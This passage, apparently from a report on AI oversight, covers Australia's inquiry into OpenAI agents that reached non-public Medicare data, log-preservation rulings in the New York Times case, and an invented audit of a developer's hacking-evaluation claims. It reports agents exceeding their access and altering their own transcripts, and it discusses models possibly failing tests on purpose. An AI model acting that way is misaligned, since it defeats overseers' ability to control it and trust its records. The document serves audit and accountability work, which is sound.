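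### Australia's proposal for evaluators

Australia's parliament began to consider audits of AI companies after OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites. In June 2026 the agents reached non-public data on a portal with statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not tell the agency that runs the portal until September. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that this was a mistake. He agreed that without OpenAI's email the breach "might not have been discovered" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

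OpenAI was still looking for other incidents. It said it was using about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. An outside inspector could not afford to repeat that search, but could check whether the search had found a sample of incidents already known from other sources.

In October the committee wrote to Australia's prime minister to propose independent safety audits, with access to company systems and a duty to report risks to the government (UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*). On 10 November the government announced that it would make independent evaluation and prompt incident reports mandatory for frontier AI companies and create a regulator to enforce this. The committee's final report followed with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises. The report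 recommends embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". Companies that train their models abroad could meet this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australian law had not changed by early December.

The committee also tried to give companies a reason to report their own failures, which the FDA had declined to do in its 1991 policy. Under the committee's proposal, regulators could not use the information in a mandatory report of possible unauthorised activity to penalise the company, but they could still investigate independently and penalise it based on the evidence they found. Companies would therefore risk less by reporting honestly. But in a case like the Medicare breach, where the government might never have known without the company's email, regulators could have trouble finding enough evidence of their own. The proposal would work better if the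 embedded evaluators could collect that evidence.

### Twenty million conversations

Before any of these inquiries, a copyright dispute had tested whether a court could make OpenAI keep and hand over its logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs, the records of its conversations with users, to measure how often it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally erased conversations within 30 days of a user deleting them.

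On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to keep conversations users had chosen to erase. Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case, upheld the order in June. The duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025 after the two sides reached an agreement, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved under the order.

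The parties next disputed which conversations OpenAI should hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million. OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million from a two-year period, and the publishers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' works. It argued that more than 99.99 percent of the conversations had nothing to do with the case and that handing them over would invade users' privacy.

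Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November to produce the full sample after removing details that identified users. In December she refused to reconsider, and Stein upheld her ruling on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had a real interest in privacy, but found that the court had protected it by reducing tens of billions of logs to 20 million, removing the identifying details and restricting who could read them. OpenAI had argued that its search would be less intrusive, but Stein held that the court did not have to choose the least burdensome method.

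The full sample let the publishers check for themselves what a search would have missed. A search can miss a great deal, as OpenAI's first selection of transcripts from the Hugging Face attack later showed. A random sample can also be used to estimate how often copied articles appear in all the logs. If the publishers had found no copied articles in 20 million conversations, they could have been 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1,500 in every 10 billion contained one.

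Although these logs recorded customers' conversations rather than safety tests, a judge could order OpenAI to preserve and produce evaluation logs in the same way if they were relevant to a lawsuit such as California's. Evaluation logs should raise fewer privacy objections, because most contain no customer's words. But a preservation order can come too late. Wang's came almost 17 months after The New York Times sued, and it could not restore conversations OpenAI had already erased. An order in California's case could not restore the agents' first message board, which OpenAI wiped four months before the state went to court.

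## How an inspector could verify an AI developer's evaluation logs

A court or regulator that obtains an AI developer's logs must still check whether they support the developer's claims. Much of the work would resemble an inspection of drug tests or reactor parts. The case below is invented, including the company and all its figures.

Northmere, an AI developer, reports that its new model K is below the company's danger threshold for hacking. An inspector has two weeks to check this, with help from a software engineer and a computer security specialist. In this hypothetical case, the law lets them see Northmere's records and run its model. California's SB 53, for one, does not provide this access.

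### Fixing the claim

"Below the threshold" is too vague to check, so on the first day the inspector has Northmere write down exactly what it means. Northmere gave model K 50 hacking tasks and ran each one ten times. The model succeeded in 80 of the 500 runs, or 16 percent, and the threshold is 20 percent. Each run could use up to two million tokens. Northmere tested a version it had trained not to refuse such tasks. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test of similar size, with 40 hacking tasks, ten runs of each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens.

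The statement also gives the version of the tasks, the scoring program and a fingerprint of the model file, so Northmere cannot later explain a discrepancy by saying it meant a different version.

The inspector then reads Northmere's safety policy, which defines the threshold by what a skilled attacker with a modest budget could achieve. The token limit therefore matters because a model that runs out of tokens halfway through a task fails even if it was about to succeed. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) explains that a tight limit makes a score misleading as a measure of general hacking ability. If a developer claims only that the model fails at that limit, the score may be correct but reveal little about an attacker who can spend more.

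### A list from the computing records

The evaluation team offers the inspector a list of its 500 runs. The inspector builds a separate population list from the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to Northmere's computers. A different team operates the scheduler, which records when each job started and stopped, which program it ran and which model file it loaded. Its records show that 640 jobs started the hacking test in the eight weeks before the report, including 140 that are missing from the evaluation team's list.

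Northmere objects that the scheduler's records contain trade secrets, such as the names of unreleased models. The engineer therefore reads them on a Northmere computer, and Northmere masks the names of unrelated jobs. The engineer picks 20 masked jobs at random and has Northmere reveal them, to check that none was a hacking test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar compromise, in which only part of an audit team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

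The scheduler's list could still be incomplete, since Northmere might have run tests on rented computers or under another program's name. To check for this, the engineer compares the company's total computing time with its bills from cloud providers. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of comparison compute accounting. They say it is technically difficult, and that auditors with limited access will probably have to take a company's word for how it used its computers.

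### Matching each run to its parts

The engineer writes a short program, which confirms that all 500 listed runs used the right model file, task version, settings and scoring program, and have full transcripts.

According to the log-analysis paper, it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what a model received, because the instructions may come partly from the test, partly from the software around the model and partly from the model's developer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says developers should also keep information about the tools an agent used. For example, if a website refused the agent's requests during a failed run, an inspector can learn little about the agent's ability from the failure.

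Because OpenAI's agents altered some of their own transcripts in the Hugging Face attack, the inspector checks whether model K could do the same. Northmere records every message on a separate computer that the agent has no password for and cannot reach. To test this, the engineer starts a run, takes the agent's place, and tries and fails to change an earlier entry.

### A billion tokens to read

At two million tokens each, the 500 transcripts could contain a billion tokens, far more than three people can read in two weeks. The inspector draws 60 runs at random and picks another 40 by risk. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that hit a limit or a tool error, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. Because Northmere benefits from a low score here, the inspector concentrates on failures that may not be genuine.

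The team uses an AI model to mark passages in all 500 transcripts and then reads the important ones itself. It runs a freely downloadable model on an isolated computer in Northmere's building to keep Northmere's secrets from its competitors.

The log-analysis researchers measured how well AI models do a similar job. They had two models look for faulty tasks in a test of 50 tasks. After checking by hand, the researchers judged 25 of the tasks faulty.

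| Reader | Tasks marked as faulty | Faulty tasks found, out of 25 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 9 |

Both models missed few faults but raised many false alarms, so they are better at choosing what a person should read than at reaching a verdict. Because the researchers checked the tasks by hand after an automated first pass, the models may have looked more accurate than they were. People also disagree about such cases, and a team at Amazon that had checked the same 50 tasks reached a different answer from the researchers on nine of them.

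Simple word searches are easier to run but miss more. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry", and found that models often refused without using any of them.

In two of the 60 random transcripts, the practice computer that model K was supposed to attack had never started. The engineer then finds the same fault in all 20 runs of those two tasks. In 12 of the 40 transcripts chosen by risk, the security specialist finds that the model was still making progress when it reached the token limit.

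The team also looks for signs that model K recognised the test, because that could have changed its behaviour. Dubois and colleagues mention a published test of harmful behaviour in which the model saw error messages that included a folder named "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later. The team finds nothing like this at Northmere, but it cannot rule out that the model failed on purpose without writing down its reasons.

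### Keeping dangerous material in the building

Some of the transcripts contain working attack code, and those from a similar biology test might contain instructions too dangerous to copy. The team therefore reads the transcripts on Northmere's computers and takes away only its notes, the scores and the files' fingerprints.

In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert of RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, drew on workshops and interviews with 39 experts to compare the dangers of giving outsiders different kinds of access. They rated the ability to change a model's internal settings as the most dangerous. They rated access to evaluation data among the least dangerous overall, but considered the risk of accidental exposure high because test results can reveal a model's weaknesses.

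For each danger, the paper lists safeguards and whether the developer or both sides should provide them. These include computers that block file exports, records of what each evaluator opened, passwords that expire automatically and rules for storing transcripts. Google supported the work, which does not cover government regulators, and the paper presents its ratings as indicative. Still, the ratings suggest that a developer has less reason to refuse access to evaluation logs than to the model itself.

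### Rescoring the answers

The engineer reruns Northmere's scoring program on all 500 saved answers and gets the same result, 80 successes. The security specialist then looks at the failures and finds six correct answers that the program had rejected because of an extra space, which raises the total to 86. Excluding the 20 runs of the two broken tasks, model K succeeded in 86 of 480 runs, or 17.9 percent.

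Rescoring is harder when another AI model does the grading, because that model may give a different mark the second time or no longer be available. The log-analysis researchers therefore want each log to include the grader's input, the grading rules and the grader's decision.

Faulty tasks can change a test's score far more than they do in this invented case. The 50 tasks that the AI readers checked came from a real test of airline customer-service agents. The researchers attributed nine of the 25 faulty tasks to conflicts between the expected answer and the airline's written policy, eight to unclear instructions and eight to errors in the database or the grading. Thirteen AI agents solved an average of 20.8 percent of all 50 tasks on every one of five attempts, compared with 40.0 percent of the 25 sound tasks. The researchers looked for tasks that agents had failed unfairly but not for tasks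 they had passed unfairly, so 40 percent may be somewhat too high.

When a test checks whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a score that is too low can make a capable model look safe, rather than mainly causing bad publicity as it would for a commercial product.

### Running the test again

Northmere has kept model K, so the team can repeat part of the test. It picks 20 of the 48 working tasks at random and runs each one ten times. In Northmere's original test, the model succeeded in 36 of 200 runs on these tasks, or 18 percent. This time it succeeds in 43, or 21.5 percent.

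A steel valve at 150 bar should behave much the same way each time, but an AI model can solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday with identical settings. The inspector therefore compares success rates instead of individual runs. If nothing has changed, the success rates of two sets of 200 runs should, 19 times out of 20, differ by less than about 8 percentage points. The range is somewhat narrower when both sets use the same tasks. A difference of 3.5 points is consistent with chance, but a jump from 18 to 30 percent would have suggested that Northmere had tested a different model or used different settings.

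The same variation makes it hard to tell whether model K's true success rate is below the threshold. If each run is an independent trial, 86 successes in 480 runs are consistent with a true rate from about 14 to 21 percent. Northmere would need about 1,300 runs with the same success rate to bring the top of that range below 20 percent.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends repeating tests whose results are surprising, important for safety or close to a threshold. It says that repeats often expose mistakes in the original test or show that small changes in wording affect the score. It also says that repeating a test is difficult because an assessor needs a nearly identical model, the exact instructions and scoring rules, and a lot of computing time, and because some tests depend on technology that a company will not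 share.

Models also go out of use quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so an inspector who arrives a year later may find that the developer has replaced the model several times. OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted the main model in the Hugging Face attack before outside investigators arrived. A firm can usually store a valve on a shelf, but a developer can keep a model testable only by preserving the model file, the software around it and computers that can run them.

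### The unlisted runs

The inspector next asks about the 140 jobs missing from the evaluation team's list. Researchers routinely remove incomplete runs before analysing a test, as Dubois and colleagues did in their example. This is reasonable for their purpose, but an inspector needs to see the files before anyone removes them.

| Jobs | What the team finds |
|---|---|
| 96 | The test crashed before the model did anything |
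| 23 | Northmere was testing a different model |
| 14 | Complete runs of model K with a limit of ten million tokens |
| 7 | No transcript, although each job had run for at least three hours |

Model K succeeded in 6 of the 14 longer runs, or 43 percent, compared with 17 percent of its runs on the same seven tasks with the normal limit. Northmere says that it was testing the cost of longer runs and stopped because they were expensive. That may be true, and 14 runs are too few to establish a rate. Northmere should still have disclosed them, because the specialist had already seen the model run out of tokens while making progress, and the safety policy refers to what an attacker with a modest budget could do.

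Northmere says an automatic clean-up deleted the seven missing transcripts. The clean-up program's settings support this explanation, but they cannot show what the model did in those runs.

### Testing an old fix

Finally, the inspector checks one past corrective action. Six months earlier, Northmere had found that its models refused some hacking tasks during tests, which made them look less capable. It trained a test version to stop the refusals. As an effectiveness check, it reran the usual 50 tasks and found no refusals.

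Northmere had first noticed the problem on those tasks, so the fix might work only on them. The security specialist writes 15 new tasks that nobody at Northmere has seen, and the team runs each one five times. Model K refuses in nine of the 75 runs, or 12 percent. The fix has helped, but refusals may still hide some of the model's ability on unfamiliar tasks.

### The inspector's findings

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
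|---|---|---|
| Did the reported runs use model K? | Fingerprints of the model file in all 500 runs | Confirmed |
| Can the agent change its own log? | The engineer's attempt failed | No weakness found |
| Did 80 of 500 runs succeed? | The scoring program rejected six correct answers | Incorrect: 86 succeeded |
| Could the model have solved every task? | Two practice computers never started | Incorrect: 48 of 50 tasks worked |
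| Does the result repeat? | 18 percent originally, 21.5 percent in the repeat | Consistent with chance |
| Did Northmere report all relevant runs? | 14 longer runs were missing from its list | No |
| Is the model below the threshold in Northmere's policy? | 17.9 percent at the normal limit, six of 14 runs at the higher limit | Not established |
| Does the fix for refusals work on new tasks? | Nine refusals in 75 runs | Only partly |
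| What happened in seven runs without transcripts? | Computing records only | Could not be verified |
| Did the model fail on purpose? | No sign of it in the transcripts | Could not be verified |

Northmere's evidence that model K is below the threshold is now too weak to rely on, though the inspector has not shown that the model is dangerous. The inspector tells Northmere to repair the two tasks and repeat the whole test with the higher limit before it treats the model as safe.

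### How much assurance two weeks can buy

Three people spent two weeks on one claim about one model, and a developer may make a dozen such claims at each release. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to show how much readers can rely on an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What it could detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
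| 2 | Months; samples of logs, computing records, staff interviews | Careless work, results chosen to look good | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; all models and records, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
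| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs throughout, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 the authors thought auditors could already provide level 1 and, with some investment, reach level 2 by the middle of the year. They were unsure whether the top two levels would be possible even in 2027. They recommended level 1 for advanced developers in general and level 2 for the leading companies. They described their cost figures as loose estimates. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, so they stand to gain from more audits.

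The Northmere team used several methods from level 2, including computing records, samples of logs and repeated tests. But level 2 also covers how the company works more broadly, and the team looked at only one test. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be accurate about the system examined and still mislead people about the company, which may be using a riskier model internally.

They also say auditors should assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason. At Northmere, that would apply if the company refused to release the 14 longer runs. Assuming the worst would be harder to justify for the seven transcripts that an automatic program had deleted.

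Few people can judge whether a hacking transcript shows real skill, and dividing the audit work would save some of their time. Gomez and colleagues propose separating audits of the model from audits of the systems around it, such as logging, access controls and monitoring. Model audits need scarce AI specialists and go out of date quickly. Auditors with ordinary experience of computer systems can do much of the systems work, and the results stay valid for longer. Northmere's internal auditors could have tested how well the log was protected and compared the evaluation team's list with the scheduler months before the inspector arrived. The inspector could then have repeated a small part of their work and spent more time on the transcripts.

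### Tests inside sealed hardware

A developer may refuse to show an auditor its model, and the auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so the developer cannot train a model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test in a protected part of a computer chip. The chip encrypts everything in that part, and even the computer's owner cannot read or change it.

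The process has four steps:

1. The chip proves to both sides that it is running the agreed software.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The chip runs the test and signs a statement that links the result to fingerprints of the model, the test program and the test data.
4. An outside tamper-evident log publishes the statement.

A customer can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that took the test.

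The paper reports a trial of this with a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using 500 questions from each of three standard tests. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the protected part of the chip, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the kind of chip that usually runs AI models. The paper says the protected option cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as a graphics processor. The second figure should be about 48 at the paper's own prices, because 21.7 compares the two unprotected options. According to the paper, newer graphics processors with built-in protection could reduce the extra cost to about five times.

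The prototype was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second, so a single Northmere run that produced two million tokens would take more than 12 days. The model fit into memory only after compression, which lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 58.9 to 51.4 percent. In a test for dangerous abilities, such a loss could put a model below a threshold that the full version would cross. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial of protected graphics processors with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but it also used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

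Sealed hardware would have proved at once that Northmere tested model K. It would not have revealed the 14 longer runs, because a developer can run other tests elsewhere. It might also have hidden the two broken tasks, since only one overall result leaves the chip in this design. Changing the test program to save encrypted transcripts for an inspector would preserve the evidence that the log-analysis researchers consider essential. Users also have to trust the company that makes the hardware.

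### Who should keep the logs?

Northmere lost seven transcripts because it held the only copies. Other arrangements would have prevented this, but each has costs.

| Custodian | Security | Privacy | Cost | Resistance to alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Dangerous material stays in one place | Nobody new sees the logs | Lowest | Weak, because administrators can change or delete files |
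| An outside archive | Thieves have a second target | Archive staff could read the logs unless the developer encrypts them | Storage and secure staff | Strong after deposit, if the archive refuses replacements |
| The regulator | One store would hold many developers' secrets and attract spies | Officials would hold much material they never need | Highest, and probably public | Strong after deposit |
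| The developer, with fingerprints lodged outside | Same as for the developer | Fingerprints do not reveal what the logs contain | Little more than for the developer alone | Outsiders can detect changes and deletions but cannot recover lost files |

The last arrangement is a sensible minimum for every evaluation. The logging computer would report each run to an outside server as soon as the run started, as the valve maker's bench computer could for its numbered tests. At Northmere, the inspector would then have known about all 140 unlisted jobs on the first day without searching the scheduler's records.

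For tests close to a danger threshold, a developer should also deposit a full encrypted copy of the logs with an outside archive. Storage would cost very little, because Northmere's billion tokens, at about four characters each, would take up roughly four gigabytes. If the regulator held the key and the archive held the files, neither could read the logs alone. The regulator would need to open a few files at random, because otherwise a developer could deposit useless ones and nobody would notice until an investigation.

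Few developers would agree to leave a model in an outside archive, because a thief could copy it and use it without the developer's safeguards, as could happen with Northmere's model K. The developer would have to keep the model itself for as long as an inspector might need to repeat the test, with a fingerprint of the model stored outside the firm. Some tests will still be impossible to repeat. If an agent used a live website that has since changed, the transcript may be the only remaining record of what the site showed.
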